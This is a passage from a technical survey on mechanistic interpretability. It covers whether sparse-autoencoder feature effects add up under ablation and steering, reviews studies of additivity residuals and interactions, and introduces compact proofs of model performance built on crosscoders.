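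Faith-Shap or the Walsh terms seem better for predicting what happens when some features are ablated, while Shapley–Taylor is better for recording how a readout built up from a chosen starting point. Neither Faith-Shap nor Shapley–Taylor gives a share of variance because, as Ma and colleagues note, Shapley weights make the presence of one feature correlate with the presence of others, so the variance no longer splits into separate parts for each order of interaction. Exact Shapley–Taylor scores also require evaluating every subset of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues picked out a few influential words before scoring pairs for this reason, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the index as needing exponentially more computation than the paper's own measure.

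### What the measured interaction depends on

The strength of the interaction between two features depends on the other features, even those that don't act on the pair directly. Suppose a third feature adds 1 to the threshold neuron's input. The neuron then outputs a + b, and the synergy is gone. If the third feature instead subtracts 0.6, the output is zero in all four cases, so neither feature has an effect and there is no interaction.

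The reference value can make just as much difference. So far "absent" has meant a contribution of zero. If we replace each absent contribution with an average of 0.5, the threshold neuron gives 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, which is exactly additive. The capped neuron gives 1 every time, so neither feature appears to matter. Dhamdhere and colleagues used different references for different models. They set the vector for a missing word to zero, but replaced a missing input to a house-price model with its average over the training data.

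Smaller changes usually look more additive. If an ablation only halves each contribution, from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold neuron outputs 0 when both are halved, 0.2 when either one is halved, and 0.6 when neither is. The second difference falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the interaction's share of variance from 33% to 5%. For a smooth readout and small changes, halving every change roughly halves the separate effects but quarters the second difference. In language models, Ma and colleagues found that halving the removed contributions lowered the additivity residual in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour. Additive effects under gentle steering are therefore weak evidence that effects will add up under complete ablation.

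The scale of the readout can even change the sign of the interaction. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the logit difference in favour of the correct one starts at −3. Each of two features raises it by exactly 2.

| Readout | Neither | One feature | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |
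| Probability of the correct answer | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy (1 if correct) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same four runs show no interaction, redundancy, mild synergy or complete synergy, depending on the scale. This problem also arises in other fields. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two variables both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* adds that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism. Poelwijk and colleagues say that researchers must first decide what independence would look like. When two proteins bind to each other, physics implies that independent effects add in the free energy. There is no equally firm basis for choosing a scale for language models,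 but the logit difference is a sensible default because it avoids the curvature added by converting to probabilities.

This affects how we should read ablation results measured in loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found a mismatch between removing contributions whole and removing them in two parts, but it notes that the loss is itself nonlinear. Some or all of the mismatch could therefore arise in the conversion from logits to loss and not in the layers before it.

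Interactions also depend on how we divide the activation into features. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the readout is the square of the sum of its two entries. If the features are the entries, with contributions (3, 0) and (0, 1), the readout is 0 with neither feature, 9 with only the first, 1 with only the second and 16 with both, so the second difference is 6. If the contributions are instead (2, 2) and (1, −1), which add up to the same activation, the corresponding readouts are 0, 16, 0 and 16, and there is no interaction. Ma and colleagues use this dependence in a control that compares an SAE's contributions with random rotations of them that keep the same total.

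The interaction's share of the variance depends on which subsets we sample. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the share for the threshold neuron is (1 − p) ÷ (1 + p).

| Probability that each feature is present | Threshold neuron | Capped neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 19% |

When most features are absent, the synergy in the threshold neuron is much larger than the redundancy in the capped neuron. At a probability of 0.75, the redundancy is larger. The rows are equally valid, but residuals measured at different probabilities can't be compared directly.

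### Patterns that resemble interaction

Two features may often appear together without interacting. "Monday" and "meeting" features, for example, might be active on many of the same texts while their effects simply add. Conversely, features that share a dimension in the toy model of superposition are rarely on together, yet switching on one can cancel the other's effect entirely. Interaction is a property of what the network computes from its inputs, rather than of which inputs it receives. Co-occurrence and interaction can be confused because the Walsh transform applies to both. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* proves that applying the transform to the probabilities of the on/off patterns, instead of to the readouts, gives averages of products of the on/off variables, which describe how those variables occur together.

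Two features with nearly identical directions don't interact if the readout is linear, because their effects add exactly. Perpendicular features can interact strongly, for example when a readout multiplies two entries of the activation. Overlap between directions matters when later computation depends on the activation's length. The second difference of the squared length ‖h‖² is exactly 2d₁·d₂, twice the inner product of the two contributions. Normalisation layers divide by a quantity of this kind, so overlapping directions could interact through them.

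A single feature can also have a curved dose response, meaning that doubling its strength doesn't double its effect. This curvature can occur without interaction, as in the readout a² + b². The product a × b is linear in each strength, but its effect comes entirely from interaction. Tsai and colleagues therefore count only interactions between distinct features. The steering tests by Guo and colleagues measured dose response, not interaction. The two properties are hard to separate when features feed the same quantity. In the threshold neuron, a and b both move along the same curve, and the bend in that curve causes the interaction. If an SAE splits one feature into two with the same direction, the curvature of a single dose response can become an interaction between two features.

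Within-prompt additivity means that on a given prompt, the effects of the features sum to their joint effect. Between-prompt additivity also requires one fixed list of effects to work for all prompts. Suppose the readout is a + b on some prompts and −(a + b) on others. The effects add on every prompt, but no fixed list predicts them. Consistent effects don't guarantee additivity either. If both features contribute 0.8 to the threshold neuron on every prompt, removing either one always lowers the neuron's output by 0.6, and removing both also lowers it by 0.6, not by the 1.2 that the separate effects sum to.

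*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a feature's effect varies between prompts. The study used three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, trained on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, the researchers inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the model with and without that feature's contribution, and recorded how the logits for all tokens changed. They repeated this in many contexts. Few features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while features involved in tasks like copying a word from earlier in the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

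Part of this scatter comes from the choice of readout. A feature that helps the model copy a word will raise the logit for "enlarged" in one prompt and for another word in the next, but its effect on the logit of the correct answer might be quite steady. Hoang and colleagues also selected the two groups of features by different methods, which could account for some of the contrast, and they studied only one layer of one model. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a typical feature provides a reusable steering direction. It doesn't show whether the effects of features add up within a prompt, because they removed only one feature at a time.

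Epidemiologists similarly distinguish interaction, in the stricter sense, from effect modification. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* gives formulas for both. Interaction compares outcomes when both variables are set by intervention, while effect modification compares groups that already differ in one of them. One example in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* asks whether attending religious services has a different effect on people born in Australia and people born in Egypt. A difference would be effect modification, because nobody intervenes on birthplace.

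A feature's effect can vary between prompts because it interacts with other features, and different prompts activate different ones. But prompts also differ in how strongly they activate the feature, in the words at other positions, and in what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. To test whether a particular other feature is responsible, a researcher has to switch it on and off within one prompt and see whether the first feature's effect changes.

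## Testing additivity by switching subsets of features on and off

An explanation usually lists a dozen or more features, too many to test in every combination, since 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Ma and colleagues sample a few hundred of these subsets for each prompt, fit an additive formula to some of the readouts, and check how well it predicts the rest. Almost all the numbers below for SAE features come from this one group's October 2026 preprint.

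### The procedure

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues take the activation h at one layer and one token position, and pick the 16 features with the greatest strengths. They keep a subset S of these and subtract the contributions of the others:

h(S) = h − Σᵢ∉S dᵢ.

Weaker features and the reconstruction error stay in place, so keeping all 16 stronger features reproduces the original activation. The rest of the model then runs on h(S) and produces a readout g(S).

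Each feature stays in with probability one half, independently of the others. Of the 384 subsets drawn for a prompt, 256 serve to fit the additive model

a(S) = a₀ + Σᵢ∈S aᵢ,

and 128 serve to test it. The model has 17 coefficients, which least squares chooses afresh for each prompt. A pairwise model adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs, making 137.

The first-order additivity residual is

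R₁ = average of [g(S) − a(S)]² ÷ variance of g(S),

where a is the best additive model, and the average and the variance run over all subsets. R₂ is the same quantity for the best pairwise model. A residual of 0 means that the model is exact, and a residual of 1 means that it predicts no better than the mean readout. In practice Ma and colleagues estimate both from the fitted model's errors on the 128 test subsets.

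They prove that the residual equals the share of the readout's variance in the higher-order Walsh terms. For any inclusion probability p,

R_r = Σ c_B² (over sets B of more than r features) ÷ Σ c_B² (over all non-empty sets B),

where c_B is [p(1 − p)]^(|B|/2) times the average of the difference Δ_B g. This is what makes the method affordable, since prediction error on a few hundred subsets stands in for tens of thousands of coefficients.

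Because this formula uses squares, sizeable interactions can produce a small percentage residual. If each of the 16 features has an average effect of size 1 and only pairs interact, a residual of 4% could come from an average second difference of about 0.15 in every one of the 120 pairs, or from only two interacting pairs, each with a second difference larger than the effect of a single feature.

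A second theorem concerns ranking. Someone choosing which features to remove may care less about the exact readout than about which of two subsets gives the higher one. If the additive model puts two subsets in the wrong order, its predicted difference has the opposite sign to the true difference, so it is wrong by at least the size of the true difference. After squaring and averaging over pairs of subsets, it follows that

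ordering error ≤ R₁,

where the ordering error is the share of all squared differences that belongs to misordered pairs. The bound permits many mistakes between subsets with nearly equal readouts, but few between subsets that are far apart.

### Residuals at the main layers

The main experiments cover three language models and six behaviours, with 1,000 prompts for each pairing of model and behaviour. In simple copying, the model must repeat a name. Indirect object identification uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". CounterFact is a collection of factual prompts. The readout is a logit difference for most behaviours, but for CounterFact it is the logit of the target answer alone. The table gives the median first-order residual.

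| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B, layer 22 | Mistral-7B, layer 24 | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | 3.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.7% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| CounterFact | 5.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Indirect object | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Greater than | 2.1% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

At these layers, a sum of 16 separate effects predicts between 92% and 98% of the variance for a typical prompt. Individual prompts can differ a lot from the median. In two examples from Ma and colleagues, the residual is 0.3% for a copying prompt in Mistral and 17% for a pronoun prompt in Llama.

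The estimator gave the expected results in two kinds of control. When the readout is a fixed linear function of the edited activation, the effects must add exactly, and the highest median residual in 11 such controls was below 10⁻¹². The researchers also built artificial readouts in which pairwise interactions accounted for 10%, 30% or 50% of the variance. The first-order residual was 0.100, 0.300 and 0.500 respectively, and the pairwise model left almost no residual.

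Additive models also rank the test subsets well. Rank fidelity, which measures how closely the predicted order matches the true order, averaged 0.978. The ordering error was between 0.0003 and 0.004, less than a twentieth of the bound in every setting. However, these figures are not independent evidence, because if the readouts follow a bell curve, a 4% residual alone implies a rank correlation of about 0.98 and an ordering error of about 0.002.

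The additive model is less accurate at predicting whether removing some features raises or lowers the readout from its original value, which users of feature lists often want to know. It gave the wrong direction for 5% to 13% of test subsets. The sampling scheme may be partly responsible. A random subset leaves out eight of the 16 features on average, and only 0.2% of subsets leave out two or fewer, so a typical set of 384 contains about one of these. The fit therefore provides little evidence about the effect of removing one or two features from the intact activation.

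Additive predictions of random ablations have been less accurate in at least one other setting. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) fits a linear model to the effects of removing random sets of components from image classifiers and other networks. For a ResNet-50 classifier with 5% of its components removed, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true outcomes, which corresponds to explaining about 42% of the variance. The best competing method had a correlation of 0.34. Accuracy declined gradually as the removed sets grew. A network has far more than 16 components, and errors in estimating their effects also lower the correlation, so the gap between 42% and the figures for SAE features doesn't measure a difference in how strongly components and features interact.

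### What pairs of features add

Adding pair terms improved rank fidelity in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. The subset with the highest predicted readout fell short of the true best by 2.7% of the range of readouts without pair terms, and by 0.5% with them. Pair terms usually recovered between 60% and 90% of the variance that the additive model missed, but only 28% for greater-than comparisons in Gemma.

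The true share is probably higher, because the pairwise estimate contains a lot of fitting error. With k coefficients and n fitting subsets, least squares inflates the error on new subsets by a factor of roughly

1 + k ÷ (n − k − 1).

For n = 256, this is 1.07 for the additive model and 2.16 for the pairwise one. The formula predicts that the pairwise residual with 160 fitting subsets would be 3.34 times the residual with 256, and the ratio in Ma and colleagues' measurements is 3.36. By the same formula, the average pairwise residual of 0.9% would fall to about 0.4% with unlimited data. Ma and colleagues warn against treating the pairwise residual as a precise estimate. The conclusion that pairs help is much more reliable, and it held in all 20 random divisions of the subsets into fitting and test sets.

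The pairwise model, with 137 coefficients, could also do better simply because it is more flexible. To rule this out, the researchers replaced its 120 pair terms with 120 terms chosen at random from the 560 possible triples, and repeated this 50 times for each prompt. The pairwise model did better than the median triple model in every combination. But the triple models were a weak comparison, since they had higher ordering errors than even the plain additive model in all 18 cases. They had 120 extra coefficients to estimate but left out the pairs, which accounted for most of the variance the additive model had missed. The control shows that flexibility alone doesn't explain the gain, but it doesn't measure how much three-way interaction there is, because no model included all the triples.

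### Residuals by depth

The residuals were much larger in early layers. At the earliest layer sampled in each model, they ranged from 11% for copying in Gemma-3 4B to 32% for greater-than comparisons in Llama. Pairwise terms also recovered less of the missing variance there, in some cases only about a third, which suggests that groups of three or more features interact more in early layers. Fitting error again makes the exact share uncertain.

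The table gives the profiles for Gemma and Llama, with the main layers in the middle column for each.

| Behaviour | Gemma, layer 9 | Layer 22 | Layer 29 | Llama, layer 8 | Layer 21 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | 11% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 20% | 4.5% | 26% |
| CounterFact | 17% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 28% | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| Indirect object | 23% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 22% | 4.2% | 18% |
| Greater than | 20% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 32% | 5.6% | 21% |

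Ma and colleagues emphasise the comparison of the earliest and latest layers. In nine such comparisons, which include Mistral and cover every behaviour in the table except greater-than, the residual fell in eight and rose only for copying in Llama, from 20% to 26%. They note that Llama's residuals do not decline steadily across layers. The middle columns show all four Llama residuals rising again between layers 21 and 27, and three of the four Gemma residuals rising again between layers 22 and 29. The main layers are therefore close to the most additive ones sampled, and the range of 1.5% to 8% would have been considerably higher if the main experiments had used Llama's layer 27.

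Depth matters partly because features at later layers have less remaining computation in which to interact. This is clearest in Pythia-70M, whose copying residual falls from 14% at layer 1 to 0.07% at layer 5. After layer 5, the model does little except normalise the activation and convert it to logits, so almost any description of the activation would look additive there. The late rise in Llama fits this account less well. One conjecture is that the strongest contributions make up a larger part of the activation at layer 27, so that removing half of them changes the length by which the final normalisation divides. That would produce interactions even without any further layers.

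### Comparing the features with rotations of themselves

A small residual could mean that the SAE found good units, or only that the downstream computation is close to linear over the tested range. Ma and colleagues separate these possibilities by recombining the same 16 contributions into 16 new pieces. If D is the matrix with columns d₁, …, d₁₆, the new pieces are the columns of DQ, where Q is a random rotation that leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. Each new piece is a mixture of the original contributions, and the 16 pieces have the same sum as before. Keeping or removing all 16 therefore gives the same activation in both versions, and only the partial subsets differ.

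When each piece is kept with probability one half, the tested activations have mean h − ½Σdᵢ and covariance ¼DDᵀ. The rotated pieces give the same mean and covariance because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. So if the learned features have a lower residual than the rotated pieces, it can't be because their edits are smaller on average or in different directions.

The residual was lower for the learned features than for the rotations in all 18 combinations. The table gives medians over 100 prompts, with eight rotations for each prompt. The residuals for the learned features differ slightly from those in the first table because of the smaller sample.

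| Behaviour | Gemma: learned / rotated | Mistral: learned / rotated | Llama: learned / rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple copying | 4.1% / 8.3% | 2.3% / 5.8% | 5.9% / 16.6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3.3% / 7.6% | 2.2% / 12.0% | 1.9% / 7.0% |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.9% / 8.1% | 2.4% / 14.1% | 10.9% / 14.9% |
| CounterFact | 5.6% / 9.4% | 5.5% / 13.3% | 8.0% / 13.8% |
| Indirect object | 2.1% / 2.4% | 1.6% / 3.8% | 4.9% / 7.9% |
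| Greater than | 2.2% / 3.2% | 6.5% / 6.6% | 6.3% / 17.8% |

The residual is typically about twice as large for the rotated pieces as for the learned features. The gap is widest for Mistral's pronoun choices, where it is nearly sixfold, and almost disappears for its greater-than comparisons, where the learned features did better on only 54% of prompts. The learned features also had lower residuals in all 33 comparisons across models, behaviours and layers in the depth experiment. However, an additive model still predicts between 82% and 98% of the variance with the rotated pieces, which are arbitrary mixtures of features. Most of the additivity therefore comes from the downstream computation and the size of the edits, with a smaller but consistent part coming from the choice of features.

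We can see what that part consists of by approximating the readout around the average activation. Let uᵢ be 1 if piece i is present and −1 if it is absent, let ∇g be the gradient of the readout, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order,

g(S) ≈ constant + ½ Σᵢ uᵢ(∇g·dᵢ) + ¼ Σᵢ<ⱼ uᵢuⱼMᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀHdⱼ.

The diagonal entries Mᵢᵢ describe how the readout curves as a single feature's strength changes. They are multiplied by uᵢ², which is always 1, so they only add to the constant. Only the off-diagonal entries, which describe curvature between pairs of features, contribute to the residual. A rotation changes neither the sum of the squared entries of M nor the total variance of the first-order terms. It can only move curvature between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries.

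For example, suppose the contributions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), nothing else is in the activation, and the readout is the square of the first entry. Switching the first feature on raises the readout from 0 to 1, switching on the other two doesn't change it, and the residual is 0. The pieces (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) are a rotation of the originals and also add up to (1, 1, 1). The second and third pieces each give a readout of 4/9 alone, but together they give 16/9. The residual for these pieces is 23%, even though the readout is the same curved function.

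To second order, a lower residual for SAE features means that more of the curvature lies along single features and less between them. The total curvature need not be lower. In the example, the first feature at half strength has only a quarter of its full effect, and a test that only switches features fully on or off can't reveal this. Such curves can be steep in real models. Petrova, Giglemiani and colleagues, in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, describe earlier work in which the final layer changed almost like a step as an early-layer activation was pushed further. A feature that behaves this way could appear perfectly additive in an on/off test and still give poor control when its strength is adjusted to steer the model.

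The comparison may favour the learned features, because subsets of the original contributions keep every feature's strength between zero and its normal value, while subsets of the rotated pieces can go outside this range. In the example, the first entry runs from −⅓ to 4/3, so some rotated subsets contain a negative amount of a feature and others more than the full amount. Matching the covariance equalises these excursions only on average. If a negative amount of a feature makes the model behave erratically, the rotated residual will be larger for that reason. A comparison with a different dictionary, or with pieces that stay within the normal range, would help show how much this matters.

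### Steering with sixteen added features

Steering adds features that may be inactive, and Ma and colleagues found that its effects are far less additive than those of removing active features. They took their features from *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which searches each layer of a model for the SAE feature whose strength correlates best with correct answers. Each feature's steering vector is its direction multiplied by its average strength on correctly answered examples.

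Ma and colleagues used 16 of these features in Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer between 12 and 30. They tried 1,024 combinations of the features, using half for fitting and half for testing. For each combination, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. They used 100 questions from each of 14 subjects.

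| Subject | Additive residual | Pairwise residual | Additive rank fidelity | Pairwise rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Engineering | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Chemistry | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Maths | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Law | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

A sum of separate effects predicts only about a third of the variation in overall accuracy. Adding pair terms helps a good deal overall, but it raised the residual in five of the 14 subjects and lowered rank fidelity in four, with law the worst case. Features may still interact in those subjects, because fitting error inflates the pairwise residual more than the additive one. By the same formula for fitting error, fitting on 512 combinations inflates the pairwise residual by a factor of 1.37 and the additive residual by 1.03. Pair terms therefore have to explain about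 a quarter of what the additive model leaves unexplained before adding them lowers the measured residual.

The steering estimate is also noisy in other ways. In a separate check with 256 combinations for fitting and 128 for testing, the additive residual for 16 features was 0.78 instead of 0.64. The smaller fitting set should raise the residual by only about 0.02, so most of the gap probably comes from the small number of test combinations. In the same check, the residual was 0.26 for six features, 0.66 for ten and 0.58 for 14. Steering with many features at once seems far from additive, but the second digit of any of these residuals is not very reliable.

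The two experiments differ in their readout, in the placement of the features and probably in how much there was to explain, so we can't conclude from 0.64 that SAE features interact ten or twenty times as much when added as when removed.

Features with additive effects on the logits can have synergistic effects on accuracy, as in the earlier example of two features that change the answer only together. Their effects can also be redundant, when the correct answer's logit starts so close behind the highest that either feature alone is enough to make the answer correct. If there are equal numbers of questions of both kinds, the interactions cancel and accuracy is additive. A surplus of either kind leaves an interaction in the total, and with 100 questions in a subject, this is likely to happen by chance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing a certain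 pair of units from a small network that classifies handwritten digits caused errors on more than half of the images in one class, although the network classified those same images correctly after losing either unit alone. The error counts show a large interaction, but the underlying scores might have fallen fairly steadily until they crossed the threshold for an error.

Features added at different layers can interact in more ways. In the removal experiment, all 16 edits go into one activation, and the first nonlinear step receives their sum. When one steering vector is added at layer 12 and another at layer 20, the layers in between transform the first vector before the second joins it, and may strengthen or weaken the property that the second adds. Cho and colleagues suggest making their steering vectors perpendicular to reduce "redundant amplification across layers". They also found that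 adding an SAE's constant offset c along with the feature could help at a single layer, but that across many layers the offsets built up and disrupted normalisation.

Finally, the residual is a share of the variance, which may itself be small. When Cho and colleagues tested the MMLU-Pro features for Llama one at a time, only five of 31 improved accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, adding one feature at every layer raised MMLU-Pro accuracy only from 30.4% to 30.9%. On 1,400 questions, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.07 percentage points. If most of the 16 features do little, a large part of what the additive model fails to predict could come from a few questions where two answers are nearly tied and a small change switches the model's choice. Repeating the experiment with the same features and combinations, but measuring the average logit difference instead, would show how much of the 0.64 is due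 to measuring accuracy.

Cho and colleagues' results hint at real interaction between features. One version of their method keeps only the features that improve accuracy when added alone. If the features' effects simply added, discarding the rest would never reduce accuracy, apart from sampling error. But on MMLU, an easier exam, Gemma-2-2B scored 55.5% with the full set and 54.7% with the pruned set. That difference is within the variation between random seeds, so it is only weak evidence of interaction. On a test of bias in answers to ambiguous questions, the pruned set did better, scoring 66.0% against 62.1%.

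The strength of steering also matters. The model refused 46% of harmful requests without steering. When all the steering vectors were scaled together, it refused 60% at the normal scale and at 1.5 times that scale, but only 7.5% at twice the normal scale. Even a perfect model of the on/off combinations at the normal scale contains no information about that drop.

### Other attempts to combine steering directions

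Most research on combining steering directions uses vectors from pairs of contrasting texts, not SAE features, and judges the results by the model's written output. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 such vectors for traits of writing style, such as a formal tone or the use of rhetorical questions. Each vector was the average activation over texts with the trait minus the average over texts without it. For each trait, they tuned the layer and strength to express the trait as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent. A language model scored the outputs from 0 to 100 for how strongly they expressed the trait and, separately, for coherence.

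Applying two vectors at once lowered average trait expression by between 16 and 40 points compared with single vectors, depending on the model and the method of combination. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested traits at all. But several of the methods average the vectors, which roughly halves the strength of each vector in a pair and would weaken the traits even if the effects added exactly. Applying each vector at its own layer at full strength is a fairer test. That method lowered expression by 27 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 19 in Llama-3.1 8B, and coherence dropped to 41 and 48, well below the researchers' threshold of 75.

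Even this comparison doesn't isolate an interaction, because an additive account allows the second vector to have its own effect on the first trait. A vector for short, punchy sentences may well reduce formality when used alone. If so, adding it to a formality vector should lower formality even if the two don't interact. To find the interaction, Subbiah and colleagues would also need the first trait's score under the second vector alone and its score with no steering. Each vector had also been tuned to be about as strong as it could be without harming coherence, so two together were likely to exceed that limit.

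Evidence is mixed on whether to add vectors at the same layer or at separate layers. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) cites one earlier study in which adding several vectors at the same layer could be destructive, and another that had more success with separate layers. Subbiah and colleagues got the most coherent text by averaging vectors of equal length at a single layer, and they suspect that using separate layers amplifies several effects at once. Their methods also differed in steering strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice.

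*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* groups SAE features that are active together into components for countries and for relations, such as a country's capital. Amplifying a country component and a relation component together makes the model give an answer that fits both. Additive effects on the logits would be enough to produce this result, without any interaction between the components. If a "Japan" component raises the logit of everything Japanese by 3, and a "currency" component raises the logit of every currency by 3, then "yen" gains 6 and can overtake all other tokens. Successful composition is therefore little evidence for or against additivity until someone measures the separate effects on a fixed readout.

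### Does a low residual identify the features a model uses?

The residuals at the main layers don't by themselves show that the model computes with the features in the list. If the readout is a linear function of the activation, any 16 vectors, including random ones, give a residual of exactly zero. The closer the downstream computation is to linear, the less a low residual depends on the choice of features, which is why the very low figures for late layers in small models are so uninformative. The comparison with rotations is better evidence because it holds the downstream computation fixed. In that comparison, the learned features do better than random mixtures of themselves, but many other sets of directions might do as well or better.

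The additive model needs 17,000 coefficients to cover the 1,000 prompts of a single behaviour in a single model, so it is not one explanation that covers many prompts. The residual measures only how closely the features' effects add up within each prompt. The results of Ma and colleagues don't settle whether a feature has a stable role across prompts. To test this, a researcher could fit the feature's effect on some prompts and use it to predict the effects of ablations on others, allowing for differences in the feature's strength.

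The list of features is also incomplete, because an SAE often has dozens of active features on a token and the 16 strongest may not have the largest effects. At layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, increasing the number of tested features from 6 to 20 raised the residual from 2.1% to 3.2% for copying, from 5.5% to 6.9% for indirect objects, and from 4.6% to 8.7% for greater-than comparisons. Some increase is unsurprising, since the number of feature pairs grows from 15 to 190. The residual with every active feature included is unknown.

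Fitting error makes the residuals larger on average, so it is not a reason to doubt the low ones. With 256 fitting subsets, it raises the additive model's residual by only about 7%, so a reported 4.0% would be roughly 3.7% without it. Chance variation between samples is larger. When Ma and colleagues drew five fresh sets of subsets for the same prompts, the residual for a single prompt typically varied by about 14% of its value.

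Conversely, a high residual is not evidence that a model ignores the features. In the idealised version of the January prompt, the model uses both features by construction, yet the additivity residual is one third.

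## Measuring interactions inside one layer from the weights

Switching features on and off shows how much their combined effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects, but not where in the network the difference arises. A single MLP neuron can be examined directly. Its input is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so we can calculate how much each feature contributes to that input from the feature's strength and direction and the neuron's weights. *Interactions between crosscoder features* scores interactions at each neuron in this way, without ablating any features. The score comes from an attempt to prove how well a model performs.

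### Proofs as a test of understanding

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to guarantee something about its performance without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write a program that computes a number b from a model's weights, and they prove that, whatever the weights are, the model's true average score is at least b. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. The bound is tight if b is close to the true score.

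We can prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy without understanding the model. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Without any computation, we can guarantee only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Running the model on half the inputs can guarantee an accuracy of up to 50%. By this standard, an explanation of the model is useful if, for the same amount of computation, it leads to a tighter bound than running the model on a subset of the inputs.

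Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has no MLP and one attention head, which attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The first proof was to run the models on all 16.8 million inputs, which took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.9%. A second proof used only the split of the model's computation into a few separate paths. It guaranteed 95% accuracy with about four million times less computation. A third also used the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. This cut the computation by another factor of 16, but lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 70%.

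A loose bound can come from the worst-case assumptions in a proof as well as from a poor explanation. The models did not get worse between the second proof and the third. But a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. For example, zeroing the part of attention that depends on position left the accuracy at 99.9%, but a proof still has to allow for the most harm that part could do. The problem grows when several approximations follow one another. When the researchers approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

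Some evidence suggests that better explanations give tighter bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter for models whose attention more closely matched the simplified description, although in the clearest case the match accounted for only 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the length of the proof. The main practical obstacle is that researchers have had to write each proof by hand, for one small model and one task at a time.

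### Three sources of error

A crosscoder could replace the handwritten explanation, because one list of feature strengths describes the activations at every layer. In *40*, a podcast interview by Filan (2025), Jason Gross, who worked on both projects, describes a proof that would include the feature strengths for every input in the dataset. Training the crosscoder and finding these strengths takes a lot of computation, but only the time needed to check the proof counts towards its length. The checker would first calculate the loss the model would have if its last activation were the crosscoder's reconstruction. It would then have to bound how far the real activation can be from that reconstruction, working upwards from the first layer.

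Let hˡ be the activation after layer l, and let fˡ be the function that the layer computes, so that hˡ = fˡ(hˡ⁻¹). The crosscoder reconstructs this activation as Wˡz, with the same strengths z at every layer and, in this case, no constant offset. Suppose we already know that the reconstruction at the previous layer is off by at most εˡ⁻¹. Feeding that reconstruction through the layer gives a halfway point, fˡ(Wˡ⁻¹z), and the distance we want is at most the sum of the distances to and from it:

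‖hˡ − Wˡz‖ ≤ ‖fˡ(hˡ⁻¹) − fˡ(Wˡ⁻¹z)‖ + ‖fˡ(Wˡ⁻¹z) − Wˡz‖.

The first term on the right is the inherited error. It is at most Kˡεˡ⁻¹, where Kˡ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs.

The second term is the error that would occur even if the layer received the reconstruction instead of the real activation. To divide it further, give each feature v a function gᵥ that predicts what the feature contributes to the layer's output at strength zᵥ, whatever the other features are doing. Then

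‖fˡ(Wˡ⁻¹z) − Wˡz‖ ≤ ‖fˡ(Wˡ⁻¹z) − Σᵥ gᵥ(zᵥ)‖ + ‖Σᵥ gᵥ(zᵥ) − Wˡz‖.

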